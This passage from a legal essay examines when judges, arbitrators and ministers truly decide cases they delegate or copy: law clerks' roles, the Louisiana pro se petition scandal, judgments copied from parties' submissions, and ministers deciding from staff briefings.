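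These answers work better for a single case than for a whole career. If a justice almost always follows clerks' advice on votes and wording, year after year, that is some evidence that the clerks were deciding, although the pattern would look the same if he had picked clerks who thought as he did. The most useful evidence would be the times Blackmun rejected a recommendation or made a clerk start again. Statistical studies of style can estimate how much of the text clerks wrote, but they cannot determine who chose the result.

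### When a clerk's conduct became an issue in the case

Potter, a career law clerk, found that "law clerk" appears in more than 10,000 American judicial opinions, many about something else, such as lawyers' fees. He looked for clerks who had done things no clerk could properly do, and found a couple of dozen who had harmed the case they were working on by what they did, mostly on a judge's instructions. In substantially more cases, courts had rebuffed parties who tried to make an issue of a clerk's conduct.

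One judge sent a clerk on an improper errand in a suit that Price Brothers, a maker of concrete pipe, brought against Philadelphia Gear. The suit was over parts for a machine that wrapped pipe in wire. The judge heard the case in Ohio without a jury and awarded Price Brothers $125,864.15. Philadelphia Gear's lawyer then swore that, before the trial, the clerk had travelled to the Price Brothers plant in New York and watched the machine. The judge refused to amend his findings and did not say whether the trip had taken place.

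The appeals court in *Price Brothers Company v. Philadelphia Gear Corporation* (Peck, 1980) held that a judge may not direct a clerk to do what the judge is forbidden to do, such as look for facts outside the record when sitting without a jury. The court did not know what the clerk had done, so it sent the case back for a hearing on the clerk's trip, including who had ordered it and what the judge had learned from it.

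A different trial judge took evidence from the clerk, the original judge's secretary and the lawyers, and the original judge submitted a statement. Their accounts showed that the clerk had gone on the judge's instructions, with no lawyer from either side present. In a second opinion, Peck (1981) presumed that this had harmed Philadelphia Gear, because Price Brothers controlled the machine and could have shown it at its best. He then found the presumption rebutted and the error harmless, because the clerk and the judge had both explained that the visit was meant to help the judge follow the evidence at trial, and nothing indicated that the judge had used the clerk's report as evidence.

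The court thus relied largely on the word of the two people whose conduct was in question, much as the English court did in *P v Q*. Philadelphia Gear won the appeal anyway, because Peck also held that the trial judge was wrong to find that the company had breached any warranty.

In *Parker v. Connors Steel* (1988), the complaint was about the appearance of bias. The clerk's father was a partner in a law firm representing the defence, and the clerk had held a hearing with the lawyers while the judge was absent. The Eleventh Circuit asked whether a disinterested lay observer who knew all the facts would doubt the judge's impartiality, a test the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida later quoted. The appeals court held that the judge should have withdrawn, but treated his failure to do so as harmless because it was reviewing his ruling afresh.

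Courts have been less forgiving when a clerk became a witness or took the judge's place. In *Kennedy v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co.* (1977), a case about a fall in a shop, the judge's clerk went to look at the shop out of curiosity after heavy rain. Through a crack in a locked door, he saw a puddle near where the plaintiff had fallen. The judge let the clerk testify and repeatedly told the jury to give his evidence no special weight. The appeals court still threw out the verdict because jurors would associate the witness with the court.

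*Riley v. Deeds* (1995), which Potter also describes, comes closer to a clerk deciding something. During a criminal trial in a state court, the jury asked to hear part of the victim's testimony again. Nobody could find the judge, so the clerk convened the court, granted the request and presided while the court reporter read the testimony aloud. The jury convicted Riley, who received a life sentence. A federal appeals court later ruled in his favour. It classed the error as "structural", meaning so basic that the court did not need to ask whether it had affected the verdict. The court also rejected the state's argument that Riley should have objected at the time, because only the clerk was there to rule on an objection.

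The clerk's ruling in *Riley* was minor, and many judges would have made the same one. In *Price Brothers* the clerk may have influenced the judge's view of the central evidence, yet the error was harmless. The cases differed because the judge in *Price Brothers* still decided the case himself, while the jury's request in *Riley* never reached a judge for decision. Popplewell drew the same line for arbitrators between helping with a decision and making it. But *Riley* went further than the English and Dutch rulings by giving the losing party relief without proof that the result might have been different.

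### The Louisiana petitions

Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal is a state court, separate from the federal Fifth Circuit, with eight judges in Gretna, a suburb of New Orleans. Its work includes reviewing petitions from prisoners who say their convictions were unjust. Most of these prisoners file *pro se* (without a lawyer), often with help from another inmate, because the state stops providing a lawyer after the first appeal. State law requires a panel of three judges to rule on each petition.

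On 8 February 1994 the court's judges decided that panels would no longer rule on *pro se* criminal petitions unless they were "special or unusual". Judge Edward Dufresne, who had proposed the change and later became chief judge, would oversee the rest. ProPublica's investigation found the change recorded in two sentences of the minutes. Dufresne's longtime clerk told ProPublica that choosing a panel for each of hundreds of petitions had become cumbersome. But the court had the lightest caseload of the state's five appeal courts. It had received 235 such petitions the previous year, compared with 1,031 at the court that covers New Orleans.

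The work went to Jerrold Peterson, the lawyer who directed the court's staff. He wrote 15 standard rulings, mostly one or two sentences long, for his assistant to cut and paste. Most rulings took Peterson a day or two. A couple of the standard rulings were labelled as grants but did little more than give prisoners access to their trial transcripts. According to former staff, three judges let their names be used on the rulings as a "pro se committee". Peterson later wrote that a judge signed each ruling "without so much as a glance at the application" and that two of the three never knew it existed.

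The arrangement also brought in money. By 1999 the court was charging $300 for each petition, usually billed to the parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) where the prisoner had been convicted. *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (The Marshall Project, 2019) argues that the court defrauded local officials by charging them for judicial review it did not provide. ProPublica puts the total at $1.7 million or more. An earlier court filing by one of the prisoners, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schexnayder, 2019), gives only $75,000, but at $300 each that would cover just 250 petitions, far fewer than any estimate of the number Peterson handled.

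In May 2007 the judges dismissed Peterson over evidence that he had told his staff to write a memo recommending a ruling for a particular defendant. The defendant's lawyer, Karla Baker, had been in a relationship with Peterson. Judges would have read that memo, whereas they had not read the petitions he had disposed of over 13 years. Two days after his dismissal, he killed himself in his office. He had sent letters describing the petition scheme to the judges, the state commission that investigates judicial misconduct and the *Times-Picayune*, the main local newspaper.

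The letters had little immediate effect. The newspaper reported the death without mentioning them, and the commission's investigation never became public. A few months later the court quietly went back to three-judge panels, without telling the prisoners whose petitions it had already rejected. Peterson had given Baker the minutes and his list of standard rulings, and the prisoners learned of the scheme when she took them to the state penitentiary at Angola in 2008. Inmates there who did legal work had long noticed that this court's refusals came back within days and in the same few phrases, while other appeal courts usually took months.

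ProPublica reported, based on the court's own records, that Peterson handled at least 5,000 petitions. That figure is probably better than the earlier estimate of about 2,400 in Reason's *Scandal in Louisiana's Criminal Courts*, published soon after the prisoners went to court. Both numbers are far larger than the 454 prisoners whose petitions the court eventually looked at again.

### The second review and its limits

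The prisoners asked the Louisiana Supreme Court for an independent review. In *State v. Cordero* (2008), the court instead adopted a plan that the Fifth Circuit's own judges had proposed. All of them, including Dufresne, had voted for it. Panels of three, chosen at random from five judges who were said to have had no part in the earlier process, would reconsider the petitions with help only from their personal staff. One supreme court justice, John Weimer, agreed that the cases needed another look but wanted judges from elsewhere to do it, "to avoid any appearance of impropriety".

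Justice Catherine Kimball defended the plan when the prisoners asked the court to reconsider. She wrote that outside judges would have cost about $200,000, and that many of the prisoners had already had their cases reviewed on direct appeal or by the supreme court itself. She also objected that allegations in a suicide note and an unproven police report, on which the request relied, were not proper evidence. She had a point, since no court had tested Peterson's account at a hearing. But that was a reason to hold a hearing, as the appeals court had ordered in *Price Brothers* over a single visit to a factory. The 1994 minutes and the list of standard rulings also supported much of what Peterson had written.

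The second review took three years. According to ProPublica, the panels found about a dozen procedural mistakes and otherwise upheld Peterson's refusals. One of the petitions he had refused came from Nathan Brown, who was serving 25 years for attempted aggravated rape and complained that his lawyer never asked for DNA testing. The court had first rejected the petition in one sentence, within about a week. On the second review, it decided that the lawyer's failure to use DNA evidence fell "within the scope of trial strategy". Tests on the victim's dress later identified another man, and Brown went free in 2014. ProPublica counts at least five exonerations among prisoners whose claims the court had denied in the Peterson years.

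Judges who later considered Brown's claim rejected it, so a judge who read the first petition might also have denied it. But a finding that the unread refusals were correct offers little reassurance, because the reviewing judges worked alongside the colleagues whose names were on the original rulings, and finding serious error would have exposed their own court to lawsuits. None of the judges involved was ever disciplined.

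Louie Schexnayder, convicted of murder in 1995, took the matter to the federal courts. He had filed 11 petitions during the Peterson years, and the state court rejected them all again in a single opinion in 2011. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 requires federal judges to defer to state courts' rulings on prisoners' claims in all but narrow circumstances. Schexnayder argued that the state court had not earned this deference because it had ignored his petitions and then reviewed its own conduct, but the lower federal courts deferred to it.

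In December 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Schexnayder's case. Sotomayor (2019), in *Schexnayder v. Vannoy*, wrote that she did not dissent because Schexnayder, who had acted without a lawyer for part of the case, had not clearly raised the point in the courts below. She added that the second review "raises serious due process concerns" and that she expected lower courts to examine how much deference it deserved once a prisoner raised the question properly. Her statement was not binding. ProPublica reports that the 454 prisoners had by then exhausted their appeals, so none of them could raise the question.

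### Why this was not ordinary clerk drafting

Staff wrote the Louisiana rulings and judges signed them, as happens with many American opinions. But ordinarily a judge knows what the case is about and chooses a result, before or after seeing the draft. If Peterson's account is right, no judge knew what the prisoners were asking for, so the judges had nothing to compare his reasons with and could not really adopt them. The rulings also contained hardly any reasons.

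It is also doubtful that Peterson decided the cases the way a "fourth arbitrator" is supposed to. None of the 15 texts he could choose from granted a prisoner relief from a conviction. A former clerk told ProPublica that the judges "never planned to give any of these people any relief anyway". On that account, the judges had decided every case in advance in 1994, and Peterson's job was to make each refusal look like a ruling. The prisoners were worse off than litigants whose cases a clever clerk decides, because the clerk would at least have considered their arguments.

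Law clerks in many courts read *pro se* petitions first and usually recommend dismissal. A judge who reads the clerk's memo, and opens the petition when something looks odd, has a limited but real chance to disagree. A busy judge who signs a hundred memos in an afternoon has much less chance. No American court has said how little attention is too little. The Louisiana case is clear because the judges had set up a routine in which, by Peterson's account, they gave the petitions no attention.

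### Why a secretary is easier to challenge than a clerk

A party to an arbitration usually knows the secretary's name, may have agreed to the secretary's tasks and can sometimes see the hours billed. It can also complain that the tribunal broke the institution's rules or the parties' own agreement. P could complain first to the LCIA and then to the High Court. A litigant in an American court has almost none of these advantages. Potter describes anonymity as one of the main principles of work in a judge's chambers, and cites a judge who referred in an opinion only to his "even-numbered law clerk". Clerks don't bill the parties, and no contract limits what they may draft.

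Evidence is also harder to get. *Law Clerks Out of Context*, the sequel to Potter's article, states the general rule that nobody can use what clerks learn in their work as evidence. It quotes a judge who found no merit in a party's claim that it had a right to cross-examine a clerk who had helped interpret a document in the case. The clerk in *Price Brothers* did testify, but about a trip to see a disputed machine. If he had only advised the judge in chambers on who should win, Philadelphia Gear would probably never have found out.

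Courts can defend this protection by pointing to the right of appeal, which parties to an arbitration usually lack. A higher judge can correct a bad ruling whoever wrote it, as Peck did for Philadelphia Gear. That is a good defence for a company with lawyers and a full record, but it did not help Schexnayder, who was already asking a higher court to correct a ruling when he petitioned the Fifth Circuit. The trial court, the Fifth Circuit and the state supreme court all summarily rejected his 13 claims. By his account, none of them gave reasons on any claim before the scandal came to light.

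## When do copied words count as the decider's own reasons?

Litigants rarely find out what a clerk wrote. But when a judge copies from one side's written submissions, the other side has the original and can compare it with the judgment. In appeals over such copying, nobody disputes where the words came from, and the courts have to decide whether the judge who used them was still giving their own reasons.

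### Findings drafted by the winning side

US federal judges who try a case without a jury must set out their findings of fact, and some have left the writing to the winning side's lawyers. In *Cuthbertson v. Biggers Bros.* (1983), a job discrimination case, the judge ruled against the employer and then told the plaintiffs' lawyers to prepare the findings. According to the appeal opinion on Justia, the judge adopted their 24 pages verbatim, apart from inconsequential changes on three pages. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Carolina and nearby states, condemned this practice many times. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) quotes a passage in which the court suggested that findings prepared this way justified "close scrutiny" on appeal.

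The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that suggestion in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Anderson had sued the city for refusing her a management job because of her sex. According to Quimbee's *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the judge held a two-day trial, issued a brief memorandum in her favour, and only then asked for proposed findings. Her lawyers wrote a detailed set, and the city objected at length. The judge's final version differed considerably from the lawyers' draft in content and organisation.

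The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt word for word the findings drafted by the winning side, but held that even those findings are the court's own. Under the ordinary standard, an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The justices also saw no reason to doubt that the trial judge in Anderson had reached considered conclusions, since the judge had announced the essential findings first and then reworked the draft. The justices could have decided the case on those facts alone, so they did not need to make the broader statement about verbatim adoption.

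*Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004) shows a limit on American courts' tolerance for judges copying a party's draft. John Bright sued a Pennsylvania county and others after a man on probation killed Bright's eight-year-old daughter. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial and supplied a proposed opinion, which the judge adopted almost verbatim. One section dismissed Bright's state-law claims under a statute that limits lawsuits against local governments. The defendants had never made that argument in their motions, and the judge added no explanation of it. CaseMine's *Affirming Judicial Independence* adds that the timetable suggested a predetermined outcome.

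The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted that *Anderson* protected findings of fact after a trial, but it treated judicial opinions differently because they are supposed to show the parties that the judge worked through their arguments. It therefore sent the case back. *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Pennsylvania, 2004) quotes the instruction "to re-evaluate" the motion to dismiss. Bright lost again, and the Third Circuit upheld the new dismissal in 2006. He had still won a fresh look at his arguments without having to prove that it would change the result, which is more than the English court in *P v Q* would have given him.

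### *Crinion* and *Cojocaru*: almost everything copied

Two appeals in May 2013 involved far more copying than *Anderson*, and in both the judges survived the complaint about it.

In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets*, a father and son had run up large debts betting on price movements through contracts for differences. The firm that held their accounts sued them and won. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) reports that almost all of the judgment came word for word from the written submissions of the firm's barrister.

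The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. According to New Law Journal's *Judgment* (2013), the court ruled that a judge may make extensive use of one side's text, with proper acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case, but must then make clear that they fully considered the opposing submissions and exercised independent judgment. A commenter on Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes one of the appeal judges, Stephen Sedley, on why this matters. Sedley thought the main function of a reasoned judgment was arguably to tell the losers why they had lost, and a judge who only repeats the winner's case leaves that out. He found that "enough can be teased out of the judgment" to meet the need, but hoped never to see another like it. The appeal judges had to search the text for reasoning that the trial judge should have made plain.

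The Canadian case began with a birth in Vancouver in 2001, when Monica Cojocaru's uterus ruptured during labour and her son Eric suffered brain damage before doctors could deliver him. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital negligent and awarded about $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost verbatim from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so, wrote 40 himself and combined copied text with his own in the other seven.

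Two of the three judges on the British Columbia Court of Appeal panel ordered a new trial because copying on this scale convinced them that Groves had not decided independently. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously reversed that order in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the court, started from a presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality, which means that courts assume a judge has done the job as sworn. To rebut it, a party needs "cogent evidence" that would persuade a reasonable person who knew the circumstances that the judge never "put her mind to the issues" or failed to reach an independent and impartial decision.

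For McLachlin, copying matters to this inquiry only as possible evidence that "the reasons for judgment do not reflect the judge's thinking". Groves had not credited the plaintiffs, but in McLachlin's view crediting a source does not show whether a judge has thought about the copied passage. She also did not see originality as part of the job, since judges routinely reuse text from cases, textbooks, briefs and law clerks. Her test is a better way to frame the problem than plagiarism, because the losing side in *Cojocaru* would have been no better off if Groves had put quotation marks around the 321 copied paragraphs.

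She found enough evidence that Groves had thought about the case. He had written some paragraphs himself, altered the amount of damages the plaintiffs asked for, accepted some of the defence's points and "rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions". The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless found serious errors in his reasoning and cleared four of the five defendants, leaving only the obstetrician liable, for not properly explaining the risks of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The nurse, for example, could not have prevented the injury by raising the alarm sooner. The Global Health and Human Rights Database quotes the court's finding that no operating room with an anaesthetist was free until shortly before 18:30, when the damage was already happening.

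McLachlin treated these errors as separate from the copying. She was right that a judge can think independently and still be wrong. But nearly nine-tenths of the judgment came from the plaintiffs, so some of the faulty reasoning was probably theirs, and a judge who had tested it against the hospital's timetable would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. The errors therefore seem to be at least some evidence of how carefully Groves checked the plaintiffs' reasoning. The court could keep the two questions separate because it could correct the mistakes itself.

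Canadian courts do not accept every copied judgment. The commenter on Slaw also describes *Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia* (1998), in which the trial judge's reasons came entirely from the lawyers' arguments. Ontario's Court of Appeal allowed the appeal because nothing indicated that the judge had tried to consider the case fairly or decide it independently.

People disagree about whether courts should tolerate copying. McLachlin defended it on practical grounds, arguing that judges are busy and the public needs timely decisions. Legal bloggers at the University of Calgary replied that copying makes clients pay their lawyers to do a publicly funded judge's writing. York University answers that winners can recover much of that expense from the other side, and that courts would be slower if judges had to write everything from scratch. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, objects on ethical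 grounds that readers expect a judge to have weighed the disputed issues from a neutral position, and that a judgment in one litigant's prose undermines that expectation even if the judge names the source.

### An award assembled from two others

In *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, the arbitrators had copied a smaller share of their award than Groves had of his judgment, but the entire award was set aside. DJO (the court used initials for the parties) was a company set up to manage new freight railways in India. Three contractors building part of the network claimed extra payment from it after the government raised minimum wages. Two other groups of contractors had brought similar claims against DJO. The same former Chief Justice of India presided over all three tribunals, but his two co-arbitrators in this case had not sat on the other two.

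The other tribunals issued their awards in July and August 2023. In November the third tribunal also ruled for the contractors on almost every issue. At least 212 of the 451 paragraphs in its award came from the two earlier awards, which the president had used as templates. DJO applied to annul the award, and the judge did so in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *DJO v DJP and others* (2024).

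The copied passages did not always fit the case. The tribunal quoted a price-adjustment clause from a different contract and so worked from the wrong formula. It applied Indian arbitration law to interest and costs, although Singapore law governed the arbitration. It discussed calculations that DJO had presented only in the earlier proceedings, and cited about 60 authorities that neither side had mentioned. DJO also made a new argument that the contractors had failed to keep the records the contract required. The tribunal left this argument out of its summary of DJO's case and took much of its analysis of the point from the earlier awards.

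The contractors called the copying a "short cut" to expressing conclusions the tribunal had really reached, and argued that none of the errors had affected the result. The court considered the errors together, as evidence of how the tribunal had worked, because DJO's complaint was about the whole process. Chief Justice Menon asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had not kept an open mind. He thought the observer plainly would, because starting from an earlier award tends to anchor a decision-maker to that award's conclusions. The court did not accuse the arbitrators of bad faith.

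Four weeks later, in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *DOI v DOJ and others and another matter* (2025), another judge ruled on a majority award that also drew on related awards. Mondaq's *Natural justice and reasoned arbitral awards* reports that he set it aside too, after finding that it reproduced the earlier reasoning on all the issues with only minor editing.

### Why the amount copied did not decide the cases

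Groves copied 87% of his paragraphs and the judge in *Crinion* copied almost everything, while the *DJP* tribunal copied about 47%. The source of the text distinguishes the cases more than the amount copied. Groves copied from submissions in the same trial, which the hospital had read and could answer. The *DJP* tribunal copied material from other cases, and nobody in the *DJP* case had the chance to comment on its use.

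The Singapore Court of Appeal also objected to unequal access to the earlier cases, which the president knew and his colleagues did not. The objection is strong as it concerns the co-arbitrators, who could not independently assess material they had never seen. It is weaker as it concerns the parties, because DJO, which brought the complaint, had been a party to both earlier arbitrations, while two of the three contractors had not.

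The copied text was partly the president's own. He had signed the earlier awards and presumably believed what they said. But those awards dealt with different arguments about different contracts, so they could not show that he had considered this case. A judge can make the same mistake working alone. In *Yap Ah Lai v Public Prosecutor* (2014), a Singapore judge sentenced two offenders identically, using the same analysis from one of his own judgments despite material differences between the cases. The appeal court reconsidered the sentence under appeal and reduced it.

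A court reviewing an award cannot offer that remedy, so Menon thought courts had to pay particular attention to how arbitrators reach their decisions. The Dutch court in *Yukos* had the same limited role and still let arbitrators adopt an assistant's drafts, but Russia had not accused the arbitrators of adopting them blindly. DJO made that kind of accusation and could support it from the text of the award.

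Reusing an earlier award can be proper. In *CNQ v CNR*, which Menon contrasted with *DJP*, one arbitrator decided two related disputes between the same parties in the same way. The parties had ample opportunity to discuss the first award during the second case, and the arbitrator explained the similarities and differences between the disputes. The court let the second award stand.

### The marks of genuine adoption

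The cases suggest four signs that a decision-maker has made someone else's text their own: they ruled before receiving it, corrected it, made findings against whoever supplied it, or dealt with the losing side's best argument.

| Case | Text copied | Ruling before the text? | Corrections and findings against the source | Losing side's arguments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* | Winner's draft findings, then reworked | Yes | Considerable changes to content and organisation | City objected to the draft before the judge finished | Findings stood |
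| *Bright* | Nearly all of the winner's proposed opinion | Timetable suggested a predetermined outcome | No real changes | Dismissed partly on a ground the motions never raised | Sent back |
| *Crinion* | Almost all, from the winner's submissions | No sign of it | Few | Just enough of an answer | Judgment stood, with strong criticism |
| *Cojocaru* | 321 of 368 paragraphs, from the winner's submissions | No sign of it | Rejected some key submissions; changed the damages | Accepted some defence points | Copying did not matter; four defendants cleared on the merits |
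| *DJP v DJO* | At least 212 of 451 paragraphs, from related awards | No; the text came first | Wrong clause and wrong law left in | Missed a new argument | Whole award set aside |

An early ruling is good evidence that the draft did not produce the result. But the ruling has to come after the decision-maker has considered the arguments, or it shows prejudgment, as the timetable in *Bright* seemed to. The Louisiana judges had in effect decided prisoners' petitions before anyone filed them. Even a well-timed ruling reveals little about the reasons. The Fourth Circuit disliked judges naming the winner and then leaving the winner to work out the reasons.

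An obvious mistake left uncorrected in the final text suggests that nobody read it closely. In *Lim Chee Huat v Public Prosecutor* (2019), a Singapore judge reproduced one side's submissions, including a typing error, and the appeal court found that a reasonable observer could conclude he had not exercised independent judgment at all. The court then reviewed the evidence itself and reached the same outcome. The AI output that some judges have since left in their rulings also suggests a lack of close reading. A clean text proves much less, since the draft may have been clean when it arrived.

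Findings against the party that wrote the draft are stronger evidence of independent judgment, because a judge who rejects part of a party's case has probably compared it with something else. These findings should concern an important issue, since a judge could easily look independent by reducing the damages slightly while letting that party's draft decide liability.

The answer to the losing side's best argument is probably the most informative of the four. A party's draft is advocacy and will usually understate the opposing case, so a judge who answers that case fairly must have gone back to the other side's submissions. The loser also needs this answer more than any other part of the judgment. In *DJP* the missing argument was more troubling than the wrong contract title, because the tribunal might never have considered what DJO was now saying.

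### The perfect draft

Suppose a judge hears the whole case, reads both sides' submissions and then receives a draft that is correct on every point and fair to the loser. She checks it against the evidence, agrees with all of it and signs it unchanged. She has fully adopted the reasons, but she has corrected nothing and made no finding against the source, and the draft's author wrote the answer to the losing side. Unless she announced a ruling beforehand, none of the four signs comes from her own work. A colleague who signed the same draft without reading it would issue an identical judgment.

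The signs are therefore evidence of adoption, but a judge can adopt a text without leaving any of them. The difference between the two judges is that the first would probably have caught the errors in a bad draft, while the second would have signed it anyway. A reader cannot tell from one perfect draft which kind of judge signed it.

Courts deal with this through the burden of proof. Under *Anderson* and *Cojocaru*, both judgments would normally stand, because the losing party has no evidence against either judge. That is fair to the careful judge but also protects the careless one, which does limited harm where a higher court can check the merits, as the Supreme Court of Canada did for the nurse and the hospital. If an arbitrator carelessly signs a flawed draft, the award may never get that check.

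A careful judge can show with little extra work that the reasons she copies are her own. She can give her decision and main reasons before asking for a draft, as the judge in *Anderson* did, or write a few paragraphs herself on the argument that came closest to changing her mind. Rewording the draft would take longer and be weaker evidence, because a judge can paraphrase without thinking. If Groves had done that with the plaintiffs' submissions, the hospital could not have pointed to 321 copied paragraphs.

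## How much must the decider read, and can a summary stand in for the file?

A judge who copies from the parties' submissions has at least received them, but ministers and senior officials often work from a briefing that their staff condensed from a much longer file. Before anyone drafts reasons, the staff have already chosen which facts and arguments the decision-maker will consider. American and Australian courts allow this, but they have had to work out when an official who relies on a briefing is no longer making the decision.

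### The *Morgan* cases

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute let him do so only after a "full hearing". In fifty lawsuits, the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him in private. The trial court struck out the allegation.

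According to the syllabus of the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), an order by the Secretary of Agriculture is invalid if an assistant heard and considered the evidence and arguments but the Secretary did not. The Court wrote, in a phrase later courts often quoted, "The one who decides must hear". The Secretary's order had claimed "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court would not treat such statements as conclusive, because that would let officials satisfy the statute "by mere assertion".

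The same opinion made the rule less strict than the phrase suggests, since "hear" meant something closer to "consider". Competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the officer who made the decision considered and appraised the evidence that justified it.

The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, "to get its drift". He had read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and had discussed the case with officials of the department's Bureau of Animal Industry. He had then signed the bureau's 180 findings, changing only a few rates. He said the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the bureau's men.

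In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court struck down the order mainly because of how the Secretary had obtained the findings. The Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. But the bureau that had in effect prosecuted the agents had also written the findings and discussed them with him in private. The agents first saw the findings when they received the final order. Chief Justice Hughes compared this to a judge secretly letting the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings. In *Anderson*, by contrast, the city saw the winner's draft and objected to it before the judge finished the findings.

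Five weeks later, when the US Supreme Court refused to rehear the case, it explained its ruling differently, saying that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that he had understood the evidence. The dispute returned to the Court in 1939, over money that the trial court was holding, and again in 1941, when the Court upheld a new order and said that the Secretary should not have been questioned about his reasoning. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but parties lost the best way to show that an official had not done so.

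The requirement to show parties the proposed findings has been easier to apply, because it does not depend on what an official was thinking. The government's lawyers told the Court in 1938 that the department had made showing them its standard practice in September 1936, a few months after the first ruling.

### Deciding in a minister's name

English law avoids much of this difficulty by letting the official who reads the file also make the decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld an official's wartime order, made on a minister's behalf, to requisition a factory. Under the Carltona principle, officials may exercise many of a minister's powers in the minister's name, and the law treats their decisions as the minister's own. Ministers have too many powers to exercise them all personally, and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

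The principle does not apply when a statute reserves a power to the minister personally. Hearsay's *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (2023) describes *Davis v Minister for Immigration*, a case about Australian officials who had been making decisions that the Migration Act reserved for the minister personally. The principle also does not apply when a minister could leave a decision to officials but chooses to make it. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* distinguishes delegates and agents, who decide for the minister, from staff who write a summary on which the minister decides and who legally make no decision themselves.

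The leading Australian case on summaries is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986). At an inquiry into an Aboriginal land claim, a mining company was vague about the location of one of its deposits. It later gave the government a fuller account, but the minister approved the land grant without learning of it. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a summary, which may leave out insignificant facts. But if the summary leaves out a material fact that the minister has to consider, the minister has not considered it, and the decision is invalid. The law attributes the department's knowledge to the minister, so the minister cannot plead ignorance of what the staff knew.

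### Forty-three minutes for two files

At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, Australia's Federal Court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men with past links to motorcycle gangs, and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The department had been preparing for the minister to cancel the visas again that evening, before their release. It planned to rely on a power that only the minister can use, which lets the minister cancel a visa in the national interest without first hearing from the holder.

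The two files, about 370 and 330 pages long, reached the minister's Brisbane office by email at 7:37 and 7:43 pm. He cancelled one visa at 8:18 and the other at 8:25. In each case he signed the only draft reasons the department had given him, without changes.

In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, after allowing five minutes for printing. The judges held that this was too short for the "active intellectual process" the law required, and set aside both decisions. The minister had signed statements that he had given "full consideration" to all the information. The judges accepted that he might have believed this, but his belief did not settle the matter. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion.

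The minister did not have to read every attachment. Reading all 700 pages in 43 minutes would have meant spending less than four seconds on each, but a quick reader could finish the two briefings and two sets of draft reasons, about 41 pages in total, in that time. The Federal Court of Australia also required him to decide whether to open the attachments and to think about what cancellation would mean for two families. The draft reasons repeatedly said that he had "considered" or "accepted" some point, and the judges held that each such statement should reflect a state of mind he had actually formed.

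Donnelly (2018) agrees with the result but finds the judgment paradoxical, because the judges found that the minister lacked the time to consider the cases properly, yet also took some trouble to show that he had engaged with parts of the decision. For example, they relied on the signed reasons as evidence that he had considered whether to act without notice. If the department wrote those reasons and the minister had no time to think about them, they are poor evidence of what he thought.

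Few challengers will have a timeline as exact as this one, which came partly from evidence the court ordered while investigating why the men were still in detention. The argument is also much harder to make when the minister spent longer on the decision. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia rejected a similar complaint about a minister who had spent about an hour on a cancellation. Showing that a minister signs drafts unchanged is not enough either. In another 2017 appeal, the same court ruled against a visa holder who pointed out that the minister had for some time been signing, without change, reasons that somebody else prepared.

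### *McQueen*: 213 unread pages

Joseph McQueen, an American citizen living in Australia, lost his visa in 2019 under a provision that makes cancellation mandatory for certain prisoners. He asked the minister to reverse the decision and submitted 213 pages of material, including a handwritten request, letters from his partner and from children in his care, and a parole board's finding that he would not pose an unacceptable risk to the community.

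The department gave the minister all of this, along with a 13-page briefing and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister could have left the case to an official but took it himself. He read only the briefing and the draft before signing. The proof of his decision was a photograph of a ring binder open on someone's lap in a car.

The trial judge and three appeal judges ruled that a minister who decides personally must look at what the applicant, McQueen, actually wrote. The appeal judges stressed that McQueen was trying to persuade someone, and that his own handwriting might leave a different impression from a typed summary. They also noted that he could have appealed to a tribunal on the merits if an official had made the decision, but not when the minister made it.

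In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed with the appeal court. They held that the minister had to understand and evaluate what McQueen said, but could do so from a summary that was accurate and gave "a full account of the essential content". Every summary loses some detail and tone, and it was not a legal error that the minister might have formed a different impression from the originals. Five of the judges added that the appeal court had accepted that the minister need not read every word, but had never explained how much reading would be enough. McQueen had not identified anything important that the briefing got wrong or left out.

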